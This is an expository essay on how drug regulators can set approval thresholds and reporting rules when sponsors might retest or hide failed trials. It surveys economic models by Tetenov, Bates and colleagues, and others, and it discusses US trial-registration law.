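So far, the evaluator has had to guess the number of hidden tests, but a regulator that sets the threshold for a pass can also influence that number, even if it never sees the failures. This is because a sponsor retests only if it expects to gain, and the gain depends on how easily a useless drug can pass.

### When another trial pays

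Suppose a trial costs c, approval is worth V to the sponsor, and a useless drug passes with probability α (alpha). A sponsor that retests a useless drug until it passes needs 1/α trials on average and spends c/α. This is profitable if c/α is less than V, or in other words if

α > c/V

If a trial costs $30 million and approval is worth $1 billion, c/V is 3%. If a useless drug passes 5% of the time, getting a pass takes 20 trials on average and costs $600 million, so the sponsor makes $400 million. If it passes 2.5% of the time, getting a pass takes 40 trials on average and costs $1.2 billion, so the sponsor loses $200 million.

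A limited budget changes how much the sponsor makes or loses on average, but not whether it makes or loses money. Each trial of a useless drug costs c and brings in αV on average, however many trials have failed before. If one such trial loses money on average, so does any series of them. Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, draws the same conclusion about a sponsor that runs many trials and picks the best result. A threshold that deters a sponsor from testing a drug it knows to be useless therefore also deters it from retesting that drug in secret.

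Most sponsors don't know whether their drug works. Suppose the sponsor in the running example shares the evaluator's prior of 10%. With a 2.5% limit on false passes, the first trial has about a 10% chance of passing, so it brings in about $102 million on average, well above its cost. After one failure, the drug has only a 2.2% chance of working, but another trial would still bring in $42 million on average. After two failures, a third trial would bring in less than $29 million, so the sponsor gives up.

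An evaluator who knows these costs can work out that the sponsor ran at most two trials, so a drug shown to have passed has a 68% chance of working. With a 5% limit, the sponsor would never give up, because even a drug that is certainly useless brings in $50 million per trial on average. Showing a pass would then leave the drug's chance of working at 10%.

### Tetenov's deterrent threshold

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014) had earlier set out the theory behind this condition. In its model, a regulator announces a threshold, and a sponsor that knows how good its drug is decides whether to pay for a trial. The regulator doesn't know which drugs sponsors might bring and wants to guard against the worst case.

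When sponsors take the approval threshold into account in deciding whether to test, the regulator can keep out harmful drugs and still approve good ones by setting the false-pass rate at c/V, where c is the cost of one test and V is the value of approval for a drug no better than the existing treatment. Sponsors of worse drugs then don't test them. A stricter threshold would reject more good drugs without keeping out any more bad ones, while a looser one would make some harmful drugs worth testing. Sponsors of good drugs may retest after a failure, but this does no harm in the model because only good drugs are tested. If sponsors tested drugs regardless of the threshold, the regulator could avoid approving harmful drugs only by approving nothing.

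A Bayesian regulator with a prior over possible drugs would always choose a threshold somewhat looser than c/V, accepting some slightly harmful drugs so that good drugs pass more often. As the share of bad proposals approaches 100%, this threshold tightens toward c/V. Tetenov notes that regulators can hardly observe that share, because the current threshold already keeps them from seeing the worst proposals.

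This affects the 10% prior in the running example. If 10% of the drugs that reach testing work, that is partly because sponsors leave out drugs that would be unprofitable to test. If a regulator relaxed the threshold, sponsors might test some of those drugs too, and the prior might not stay at 10%.

Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, puts the deterrent level at around 15% for an average late-stage trial. In the 2017 slides, Tetenov divides companies' average spending on late-stage trials, $119.2 million, by the value of approval, about $802 million, to get 14.9%. The $802 million is the average research spending per approved drug, which Tetenov uses in place of profit because an earlier study had found the two to be about equal. Drugs in the top tenth by sales earned 5.5 times the average, which lowers their deterrent level to 2.7%.

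If these figures are right, the FDA's usual limit of 2.5% suits the best-selling drugs and is far too strict for the average one. But the costs come from a survey published in 2003, and Tetenov had no data on individual drugs.

### What a sponsor's spending reveals

*Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption that sponsors know whether their drugs work. Each sponsor has a private belief about its drug and pays for a trial only if it expects to at least break even. The regulator can therefore infer something about that belief from the sponsor's decision to pay.

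A sponsor that spends $30 million for a chance at $1 billion must think the drug has at least a 3% chance of passing. If useless drugs pass 2.5% of the time, false passes can account for at most 2.5 of those 3 percentage points. So if the sponsors' beliefs are accurate, no more than 83% of approved drugs are useless. In general,

share of approved drugs that are useless ≤ αV/c

The regulator doesn't need its own prior to use this formula. The sponsors' beliefs don't have to be accurate either, because if the share of useless drugs were above the formula's limit, sponsors as a group would be losing money. Bates and colleagues infer that this isn't happening, since drug companies stay in business.

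A guarantee of 83% is weak. To guarantee 25%, the regulator would have to set α at a quarter of c/V, or 0.75% in this example. Bates and colleagues recommend roughly this rule, arguing that rejecting a good drug usually does more harm than approving a useless one.

They also show that the share of approved drugs that are useless can jump when the false-pass rate reaches c/V. In their illustration, a trial costs 1 and approval pays 100, so c/V is 1%. One sponsor in a hundred has a promising drug, with an 80% chance of working, and the rest have drugs they know to be useless. With a false-pass rate just under 1%, only the promising drugs enter trials, and about 3% of approved drugs are useless. At 1%, the other sponsors also run trials, and the share rises to 93%. The supply of useless drugs is large. Bates and colleagues cite an estimate of 30,000 abandoned candidates for every drug that reaches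 late-stage trials.

The model gives each sponsor a single attempt, but its bound also holds when sponsors hide retests. A pass by a useless drug costs $1.2 billion on average, whether one sponsor runs 40 trials or 40 sponsors run one each. If more than 83% of passes came from useless drugs, sponsors would be spending more than $1 billion per pass.

The bound does not carry over directly to a rule that requires two passes. Bates and colleagues assume that late-stage trials cost $50 million in total and that a useless drug has a 0.0625% chance of passing two trials. That chance applies to a sponsor that runs exactly two trials. A sponsor that can keep adding trials until any two have passed needs 80 on average. At $25 million each, getting a useless drug approved costs $2 billion, not the $80 billion that their figures imply. The last column of the table accounts for these added trials.

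| Rule | Value of approval | Most approved drugs that could be useless, one attempt | The same, if the sponsor can keep adding trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two passes, each with a 2.5% limit | $1 billion | 1.25% | 50% |
| | $10 billion | 12.5% | no guarantee |
| | $100 billion | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| One pass with a 0.5% limit | $1 billion | 10% | 10% |
| | $10 billion | no guarantee | no guarantee |

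Bates and colleagues conclude that the FDA could relax the two-trial standard for drugs worth $1 billion to $10 billion. Based on the last column, this seems safe only if the agency counts failed trials against a drug. If it doesn't, one pass in a $50 million trial with a 2.5% limit gives the same protection as two passes in $25 million trials.

### Cautious sponsors and varied sponsors

The formula assumes that a sponsor cares only about its average profit. In *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024) allow for companies that dislike risk and for useless drugs that earn less than working ones. They assume that the trials cost $200 million, the company has $5 billion, and a useless drug would earn $800 million if approved. The table gives the largest possible share of approved drugs that are useless.

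| Rule | Earnings of a working drug | Sponsor indifferent to risk | Very cautious sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two trials pass | $1 billion | 0.25% | 0.23% |
| | $50 billion | 13.5% | 5.1% |
| One trial passes with a 0.5% limit | $1 billion | 2% | 1.87% |
| | $50 billion | 56% | 30.6% |
| Either of two trials passes | $1 billion | 20% | 18.8% |
| | $50 billion | 94% | 84.2% |

Caution makes little difference for ordinary drugs but a large difference for very profitable ones, because a cautious company values a huge prize less. Under the last rule, a sponsor gets a second chance at no extra cost, so a $50 billion prize makes the trials worth running even if the drug has only a 0.3% chance of working. Shi and colleagues took rough costs and sales from published studies, so the percentages are not estimates of how many approved drugs are useless.

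*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models sponsors who choose how many patients to recruit. It defines a critical threshold at which a sponsor just breaks even on a drug no better than the existing treatment. Any stricter threshold is a mistake in this model, because the critical threshold already keeps bad drugs out and a stricter one would keep out some good drugs too.

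Using public figures on costs and revenues, Hossain and colleagues find that a 5% threshold suits cancer drugs, heart drugs and vaccines with roughly the median revenue for their category. For cancer drugs that earn about $5 billion, the critical threshold is between 10% and 20%. They take the match at 5% as a sign that the model describes the industry fairly well. However, their 5% counts only flukes in the drug's favour, and the comparable FDA limit is 2.5%, which would suit drugs with about twice the revenue.

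In the model, relaxing the threshold can increase the share of good drugs that fail, because sponsors start to test drugs that are only slightly better than existing ones. Regulators who judge the threshold by the trials they see could therefore conclude that relaxing it hurt good drugs, even though more good drugs were winning approval.

With a single threshold, the regulator treats confident and doubtful sponsors alike. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025) proposes that the regulator offer a menu of tests with different costs and rewards, so that each sponsor's choice reveals how confident it is in its drug.

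In the running example, where results follow the bell curves used earlier, the same trial passes 80% of working drugs with a 5% limit and 70% with a 2.5% limit. If approval is worth $1 billion, the looser limit is worth about $62 million to a sponsor that gives its drug a 50% chance of working and about $32 million to one that gives it 10%. If the regulator charged $45 million for the looser limit, the first sponsor would pay and the second would not. Shi and colleagues prove that a regulator with full control over thresholds, costs and rewards can do as well as one that knows every sponsor's belief. They test the idea only on invented examples, and a real regulator has little control over what a drug earns.

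Hidden retesting would undermine such a menu. If a sponsor paid the $45 million once and then secretly repeated the trial, each repeat would cost only $30 million and carry a 5% chance of a false pass. To prevent this, the regulator would have to know about every attempt and charge for it. Shi and colleagues say their approach suits experiments that researchers register in advance or that outsiders verify.

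The other models in this line of work also assume that the sponsor submits one set of results and hides nothing. Tetenov considers repeated trials only briefly. Bates and colleagues mention a model by McCloskey and Michaillat in which a researcher collects data in stages and reports only some findings, and the evaluator sets the threshold to allow for that. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei's 2026 model also allows secret experiments, but it is about how a sponsor persuades an evaluator, not where to set α.

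### When the evaluator expects selection

A deterrent threshold doesn't stop sponsors from repeating failed trials of promising drugs. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) shows that when the evaluator allows for this repetition, it can make the evidence either more or less accurate, depending on the noise in the measurements.

In Di Tillio and colleagues' model, a sponsor runs a known number of tests and shows the evaluator the best result. The evaluator sets a higher approval threshold to compensate. They compare this evaluator with one who sees the result of a single random test.

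The table applies the comparison to a sponsor that shows the best of ten results. The evaluator always sets the approval threshold so that 5% of useless drugs pass. With a single random test, the evaluator would approve 80% of working drugs. The spread is the standard deviation of the best result relative to that of a single result.

| Distribution of the noise | Spread of the best of ten | Working drugs approved, one random result | Working drugs approved, best of ten |
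|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (the usual bell curve) | 59% | 80% | 99.8% |
| Gumbel | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Exponential | 124% | 80% | 57% |

With normal noise, very large errors are so rare that the best of ten results is nearly always too high by a similar amount. The evaluator can subtract that amount and get a more precise measurement than one random test would give. Exponential noise occasionally produces errors far larger than the rest, so the best result depends mostly on whether one of these occurred, and it varies more than a single result does. With noise from the Gumbel distribution, which statisticians often use for extremes such as the worst flood of the year, choosing the best result only shifts the distribution by a constant. After subtracting that constant, the evaluator has a measurement exactly as precise as a single test.

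This result could help drug evaluators, because the average outcome of a large trial has nearly normal noise. But it depends on how often extreme results occur, and real trials may produce more large flukes than the normal curve predicts. The evaluator must also know how many tests were run, and Di Tillio and colleagues find that uncertainty about this number tends to reduce the benefit. Even with normal noise, the evaluator would learn more from all ten results than from the best one.

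Retesting until a drug passes is a different kind of selection, because the evaluator sees only results above a known cut-off. Di Tillio and colleagues show that this makes the evidence less accurate even when the noise is normal. In the running example, suppose the sponsor retests without limit until a result exceeds 1.64. An evaluator who still wants to approve only 5% of useless drugs must then require a result of at least 2.81, and will approve only 47% of working ones.

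An evaluator may still have a reason to tolerate selection. Di Tillio and colleagues describe situations in which a sponsor collects more data because it can choose what to show, and the evaluator benefits despite seeing only part of the data.

### Cheap tests, very profitable drugs and small markets

The cost condition gives no protection when another attempt costs almost nothing. A company may hesitate to spend $30 million on a second trial, but it can reanalyse the first one for perhaps $100,000. If approval is worth $1 billion, the regulator would have to set α below 0.01% to make reanalysis unprofitable. Requiring the company to commit to an analysis before the trial starts is a more practical defence.

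A sponsor can also reduce the cost of each trial by making it smaller. Hossain and colleagues find that sponsors of bad drugs always choose the smallest trial the rules allow, because a useless drug passes a small trial as often as a large one. A regulator that calculates c from the average trial will therefore set α too high. It has to use the cost of the cheapest acceptable trial or require a minimum size.

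Tetenov's solution is to base the threshold on what each sponsor actually spends. One odd consequence is that if sponsors knew exactly how good their drugs were, the regulator could ignore the results and approve any drug whose sponsor had spent as much on the trial as approval of a useless drug would be worth, since only sponsors of better drugs would profit from spending that much. The regulator would then be treating spending as the evidence, which is hard to defend when patients have to take part in the trials.

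The approach also requires very strict thresholds for very profitable drugs. If approval is worth $10 billion and a trial costs $30 million, the regulator needs an α below 0.3% to deter retesting. Even that may not be enough if the drug earns far more when it works. Tetenov gives an example in which a sponsor thinks its drug has a 10% chance of being good and a 90% chance of being harmful. Approval is worth 10 to the sponsor if the drug is good and nothing if it is harmful. A trial costs 0.5, and the regulator sets the threshold to deter trials of a drug with no effect, whose approval would be worth 1. The sponsor expects to gain 0.34 from the trial, but the regulator expects a loss of 0.06 because a harmful drug could pass and hurt patients.

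Bates and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out other deterrents, such as lawsuits, damage to a company's reputation and insurers refusing to pay for weakly supported drugs. Eighty late-stage trials of one drug would also take many years and many patients. Hossain and colleagues add that an ineffective drug is unlikely to earn $25 billion, because doctors and regulators would usually discover it didn't work. That is less reassuring for conditions such as depression, where many patients improve on placebo and doctors can't easily tell whether the drug helped.

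A threshold strict enough for very profitable drugs can keep useful ones with small markets from reaching a trial. Suppose approval is worth only $200 million, a trial costs $30 million, and the sponsor gives the drug a 10% chance of working. With a 5% limit, the trial has a 12.5% chance of passing and would bring in $25 million on average, so the sponsor wouldn't run it. If the regulator raised the limit to 10%, the same trial would pass 89% of working drugs and bring in about $36 million on average.

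The sponsor would now run the trial but wouldn't repeat it after a failure, because a second attempt would bring in only $22 million. A drug known to be useless would still not be worth testing. About half of the drugs approved under the looser limit would work, which might be acceptable for a serious disease with no other treatment.

As Tetenov describes it, the US Orphan Drug Act tries to lower the cost of testing drugs for rare conditions and raise the reward for approval, which brings c/V closer to the usual threshold instead of changing the threshold. This help also makes retesting more attractive, so a regulator that both subsidised these trials and relaxed the threshold could be paying sponsors to retest useless drugs.

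Varying the threshold from drug to drug would also require the regulator to know what each approval is worth. Most of these models assume the regulator knows this, but in practice the sponsor knows more about its likely sales and would have a reason to understate them, since a lower V justifies a looser threshold.

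## Deciding whether to require registration and full reporting

A strict threshold deters hidden retests only if each attempt costs enough. Regulators and legislators can also forbid sponsors from hiding tests, by requiring them to register each trial before it starts, report the result whatever it is, and fix the analysis in advance. Laws often combine these requirements, but each gives the evaluator different information.

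### What each requirement adds

An evaluator can learn from a registry how many trials there were and which drug each one tested, and so doesn't have to guess whether the hidden tests were of the same drug. Suppose a sponsor in the running example shows one pass, and the evaluator suspects unlimited retesting, so the drug's chance of working stays at 10%. If a complete registry lists only that trial, the chance is 64%. If it lists three finished trials of the drug, and the sponsor is known to publish every pass, the other two must have failed and the chance is 7%. If the other two trials tested unrelated drugs, the chance is 64% again.

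Requiring registration and full reporting also helps honest sponsors. In Dai and colleagues' model of secret experiments, if everyone knows how many extra tests a sponsor could run, the sponsor can prove that it is hiding nothing by running that many worthless tests and disclosing them all. With a registry, it can prove the same thing without running the worthless tests.

Reported results show how far a failed trial fell below the threshold. Suppose a drug has passed one trial and failed another. If the evaluator knows nothing else, there is a 27% chance that the drug works. With the bell curves used earlier and a threshold of 1.64, a working drug is more likely than a useless one to score 1.5, so the chance rises to 77% if the failed trial scored 1.5. If it scored −0.5, the chance falls to 2%.

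A fixed analysis limits the choices within each trial. Suppose sponsors can pick among several analyses, and this raises the pass rate to 90% for working drugs and 20% for useless ones. A drug that passed its only trial then has a 33% chance of working, even if the evaluator knows there was no other trial.

### What US law changed

*Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* (Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, 2025) describes how the American rules grew. A 1997 law required sponsors to register some trials, which led to the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov. In 2005 leading medical journals began to publish trials only if they had been registered at the start, and new registrations rose from about 30 a week to 220. A 2007 law extended registration to most trials from phase II onwards, required summary results and allowed fines of $10,000 a day. But the reporting rules were vague, nobody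 enforced them, and they exempted drugs that never won approval.

A regulation called the Final Rule removed that exemption for trials that finished collecting their main data on or after January 18, 2017. It also requires sponsors to say exactly how and when they measure each outcome, and to submit the full protocol and analysis plan, so it covers all three requirements. For someone judging an approved drug, the newly included failures mostly involve other drugs. They help estimate the quality of a pool or judge a related compound, but they don't reveal retests of the approved drug.

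Cunningham and colleagues compared phase II trials that finished before and after the change, using a commercial database that records when results became public. "Unsuccessful" trials include those that were negative, were inconclusive or stopped early.

| Results public within two years | Finished 2010–2016 | Finished 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All company trials | 68% | 78% |
| – successful | 85% | 92% |
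| – unsuccessful | 60% | 75% |
| Trials by other sponsors | about 20% | about 60% |

A before-and-after comparison can't exclude other causes, but the timing suggests that the rule increased reporting. Companies reported at similar rates in both periods until a year after a trial ended, which is the legal deadline. In the period after 2017, reporting jumped at that point, mainly because companies reported more unsuccessful trials.

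Many sponsors still missed the deadline. Dai and colleagues cite a 2020 study by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in which 40.9% of 4,209 trials with results due in 2018 and 2019 reported on time. These figures cover the rule's first years, and compliance may have changed since.

The running example shows roughly how much the improvement helps. Suppose a sponsor retests one drug until a result becomes public, with passes and failures becoming public at the rates in the table. If that first public result is a pass, the drug has a 58% chance of working at the older rates and 60% at the newer ones, compared with 64% under complete reporting. Hiding 40% of failures does less damage than one might expect because a useless drug that keeps failing will probably be exposed before it passes. But these rates are averages, and some companies may hide nearly everything.

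An evaluator can also learn from a registered trial that has no results after two years, because the registry reveals that results are missing. At the newer rates, the missing results lower the chance that the drug works from 10% to 5%. At the older rates, they lowered it almost as much, to 5.4%.

The fines look too small to deter a sponsor with a valuable drug. In the earlier example of a $1 billion drug with a 5% limit on false passes, each retest of a useless drug gains the sponsor $20 million on average. To remove that gain, the fine for each hidden failure would have to be about $21 million, equal to nearly six years of daily fines.

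Regulators could instead try to catch more offenders. But *Monitoring Selective Reporting*, a preliminary paper on the choice between fines and inspections, finds that more inspection makes hiding bad results more attractive if profits rise steeply enough with buyers' confidence. Buyers have more confidence in a product that survives a tougher inspection, so a seller whose bad result escapes detection earns more. A larger fine doesn't have this side effect.

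### Whether disclosure rules deter trials

When sponsors decide whether to run a trial, they know what they will have to reveal. *Trials, Tricks and Transparency* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2009) models a company that already sells a drug and can pay for one more trial. The trial either is inconclusive or reveals whether the drug is as good as its rivals. The company can hide the result but not forge it, and its profits rise with doctors' confidence in the drug.

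Suppose doctors start out 50% confident that the drug is as good, and the trial settles the question 80% of the time. The company earns $100 million if doctors are certain that it is, and proportionally less if they are less sure. With no disclosure rules, doctors who expect a trial and see no result lower their confidence to 17%. A company that skips the trial therefore earns $17 million. One that runs it earns $50 million on average before costs, so it would pay up to $33 million for the trial.

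With a compulsory registry, doctors can see when no trial was run, so their confidence stays at 50%. Skipping the trial now also earns $50 million, so the company won't pay anything to run one. The table shows the most it would pay for a trial under different rules. In the last column, profits rise with the square of doctors' confidence, which makes near-certainty especially valuable.

| Rule | Profits proportional to confidence | Profits proportional to its square |
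|---|---|---|
| No rules | $33 million | $39 million |
| Compulsory registry | nothing | $17 million |
| Compulsory registry and voluntary results database | nothing | $20 million |
| Voluntary results database only | $50 million | $45 million |

Together, the registry and the database let doctors work out how every trial went, but fewer trials take place. The company posts good and inconclusive results, so doctors infer that a registered trial with no posted result went badly. A voluntary registry has no effect in the model, because a company that stays out of it can still test in secret and publish only good results.

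The database alone does best because doctors treat a missing entry as a bad result even if there was no trial, so a company can avoid suspicion only by running one. This works only if doctors know when a company would have found a trial worthwhile, and distrust nondisclosure more than most people in the disclosure experiments did. Dahm and colleagues accept that the database alone may not suit less sophisticated readers, and give qualified support to adding a compulsory registry for them.

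The model's deterrent effect matters most for extra trials of drugs already on sale, which is the case it was built for. A company usually can't sell a new drug without a trial, so it gains nothing by skipping one. The model also allows only one trial, so a registry in it can reveal whether a trial took place but not, as a real registry can, that a company ran many.

Cunningham and colleagues looked for changes in the pace of companies' trials, rather than their total number, after the Final Rule. Before the rule, almost 70% of phase I trials had a follow-up trial of the same drug within a year, and afterwards fewer than 50% did. The median length of a phase II trial rose from about 700 days to 900. The average number of active sites, such as hospitals, two years into a phase II cancer trial fell from about eight before the rule to fewer than four after it.

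These figures show that research slowed, but they don't show how many of the missing follow-up trials companies abandoned and how many they only postponed. The slowdown also began before 2017, though after officials had announced the rule. Rising costs or new technology could explain part of it. However, universities and other non-company sponsors increased their reporting far more than companies did and slowed down little, if at all. The pattern also held when Cunningham and colleagues cut the data off at March 2020 to exclude the pandemic.

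They think the reason is that companies wait to see rivals' results, whereas in Dahm and colleagues' model a company avoids producing a bad result of its own. After 2017, companies ran cancer trials at fewer sites when many trials of related drugs had finished but not yet reported. Companies were also more likely to start a phase II trial when more drugs with the same biological mechanism were known to have succeeded, and less likely when more were known to have failed.

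This kind of waiting helps evaluators. A company that drops a drug after seeing a related one fail is using the evidence correctly, and the drugs that still reach trials should be better on average. But patients get working drugs later. Cunningham and colleagues show in a simple model that full disclosure can be worse than partial disclosure if patients gain enough from early success.

### When an evaluator learns more from hidden tests

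Some economists have found that evaluators can be better informed when sponsors are free to hide results. Herresthal (2020) describes a simple case that fits the running example in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*. Suppose the sponsor always wants approval and can run up to two tests of one drug at no cost. The evaluator approves any drug with at least a 60% chance of working.

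If all tests are public, the sponsor stops after a first pass. The drug then has a 64% chance of working, which is enough for the evaluator to approve it, and a second test could only put that approval at risk. If tests are hidden, the evaluator knows that a sponsor with one failure would have tried again, so a single pass no longer justifies approval. The sponsor has to run both tests and show two passes. This benefits the evaluator at the sponsor's expense, as the share of approved drugs that work rises to 97% and approvals fall from 125 to 66 of every 1,000 candidates.

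*Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* (Henry, 2009) reaches a similar conclusion about a sponsor that decides in advance how much research to pay for. If the evaluator can't see that amount, the sponsor does more research than it would if the amount were visible, then discloses all of it to prove it is hiding nothing. The extra research can benefit society, so compulsory disclosure can do harm. This result depends on the evaluator being able to work out how much research the sponsor chose to do. Henry also identifies cases where the sponsor does withhold evidence, and compulsory disclosure looks better in those cases.

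In Felgenhauer and Loerke (2017), *Bayesian Persuasion with Private Experimentation*, the sponsor designs each test and can decide what to run next after seeing the last result. When testing is private, the sponsor persuades the evaluator less often, but the evaluator gets better information. Herresthal explains that the sponsor runs a single test either way, but chooses a more informative one in private so that the evaluator can believe the sponsor would not have tried again after a bad result. In Felgenhauer (2017), *Endogenous Persuasion with Costly Verification*, the evaluator must pay to check how a sponsor designed its test. If sponsors may use any design, persuasion fails when testing is public but can succeed when it is private.

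#### How both sides can gain

In these models, the sponsor is worse off when the evaluator is better informed. Herresthal's main result is that the sponsor can gain as well if it too cares about the truth. The two sides must also agree when the evidence is very strong in either direction, and disagree in between because the sponsor will accept more risk.

Suppose a drug has an 80% chance of being safe. The sponsor can run up to three free tests, each of which gives the right answer 75% of the time. The evaluator wants to approve the drug if it has at least a 70% chance of being safe, while the sponsor wants approval at 20% or more. One bad result lowers the chance to 57%, two to 31% and three to 13%, so the sponsor would want to drop the drug only after three bad results.

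Suppose all tests are public:

1. Without any tests, the evaluator approves the drug at 80%.
2. If the first two tests go badly, the evaluator will reject the drug whatever the third one shows.
3. At that point the drug has a 31% chance of being safe, so the sponsor still wants approval.
4. The sponsor therefore expects to lose by testing and runs no tests, although three bad results would have changed its mind.

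If tests are hidden, the sponsor can run all three without risk to itself. It withdraws the drug if all of them go badly and otherwise shows one good result. The evaluator knows that the sponsor may be hiding two bad results. But a drug with at least one good result in three has an 87% chance of being safe, so the evaluator approves it.

The table gives the outcomes for 1,000 such drugs. The last row adds an arrangement that Herresthal does not compare, in which the evaluator can order the tests.

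| Arrangement | Unsafe drugs approved (of 200) | Safe drugs lost (of 800) |
|---|---|---|
| All tests public, sponsor decides whether to test | 200 | 0 |
| Hidden tests | 116 | 13 |
| Evaluator orders three tests and sees every result | 31 | 125 |

If no one would run tests in public, the evaluator is better off allowing hidden tests than having none, but it does better still if it can require tests and full reporting. The case for secrecy is therefore strongest where the evaluator can't require research. A drug regulator can usually demand trials before approval. In the two-test example, it could also announce that it requires two passes, and would then approve exactly the same drugs as it would under secrecy, with every test public.

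Herresthal's result for both sides also holds only if the evaluator would approve without further tests. This is rarely true for a new drug, but it could be true for a drug already on sale whose maker is considering another safety study. Herresthal extends the argument to researchers who must fix their analyses in advance. A researcher with a publishable result may avoid an extra check that could cast doubt on it.

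These models assume that the evaluator knows the maximum number of tests the sponsor could have run, which is their most doubtful assumption for drug trials. Two reported passes are strong evidence if the sponsor could run only two tests, but worthless if there was no limit. An evaluator who needs a registry to learn how many tests were run can't use these models to justify going without one.

The form of a report also affects what sponsors try to find out. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) gives an example in which a sender can investigate a claim secretly and for free, but can prove only that the claim is at least 50% likely. The sender chooses an investigation that, if it goes well, makes the claim exactly 50% likely. If the sender can also prove that the claim is at least 90% likely, it looks for evidence that strong. A sceptical receiver learns everything the sender found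 in both cases, but the sender finds out more in the second. This favours reporting the size of an effect rather than only a pass.

### Whether to publish everything

Even honest, complete reporting takes up readers' time. In *Which findings should be published?*, Frankel and Kasy (2018) ask which studies a journal should print if publishing each one has a downside, such as using up attention. In their model, readers act on a published finding and otherwise stick to a default decision. A finding is worth printing if it improves the decision enough to outweigh the downside of publishing it.

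Suppose doctors prescribe a drug when it has at least a 50% chance of working. In the running example, a pass raises the chance from 10% to 64%, so doctors prescribe the drug, but after a failure they still don't. A journal that prints only passes therefore leads to the same prescriptions as one that prints everything, while printing fewer results. For decisions that can vary by degrees, such as setting a tax rate, the best rule is to print results far above or far below what readers expected.

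The example works because there was only one trial. If a second trial of the same drug passes, doctors who never heard about the first failure will put the chance that the drug works at 64% and prescribe it, although the correct figure given both trials is 27%. Frankel and Kasy find a similar effect when they add a second period to their model, in which new information arrives. It can then be worth publishing a precise result that changes no decision today, because it will help readers make fewer mistakes later. They also show that ordinary estimates and confidence intervals are reliable for published studies only if the decision to publish doesn't depend on the estimate.

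Frankel and Kasy's model leaves out researchers' incentives, so nobody in it retests a drug to get published. They also agree that publishing everything, ideally with the raw data, would be best if it took no money or attention. Their argument is much stronger for journal articles than for entries in a results database, which take up little attention unless someone looks up that drug.

Heesen and Bright (2025), in *Publication bias is bad for science if not necessarily scientists*, ask who is harmed when journals publish results selectively. They begin with a scientist who knows exactly which results get published and corrects for it perfectly. If reading a study takes any time or effort, this scientist sometimes prefers the selective record. For example, a scientist who only needs to know whether an effect is positive or negative learns most from extreme results. A journal that prints only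 sufficiently extreme results saves this scientist from reading studies that aren't worth the time.

Heesen and Bright call that situation contrived and simulate a more ordinary one, in which readers want to estimate the size of an effect. Researchers repeat a study until one result is significant, as in the same-drug case. They compare a reader who sees every study with two who see only the significant result, one informed and one naive. The naive reader always does worse than the informed one and so has more to gain from full publication. In two of the four settings they present, a naive reader would do better with full publication at every level of reading effort they consider. In the other two, the selective record is better for the naive reader only when reading takes enough effort.

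They argue that policy should favour less informed readers, because society gets most of the benefits of science through "go-betweens" such as journalists and civil servants. These people rarely know how journals select what to publish, and the disclosure experiments suggest that even readers who do know may not correct for it. Heesen and Bright suggest that an open-minded scientist can learn how strong the selection is from published effect sizes alone. Faridani shows that this is sometimes impossible, because literatures with different degrees of selection can look identical, which is another reason Heesen and Bright's ideal scientist may be rare.

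Heesen and Bright do not recommend a particular policy. If journals accepted studies before seeing the results, for example, well-known researchers might get accepted more easily, which would make it harder for newcomers to build a career.

A complete public registry with results would address much of the concern on both sides. Journals could still choose which findings to highlight, and anyone who read about a successful trial could look up the others. Even a journalist who can't calculate a likelihood ratio could see that a drug had passed one trial out of six.
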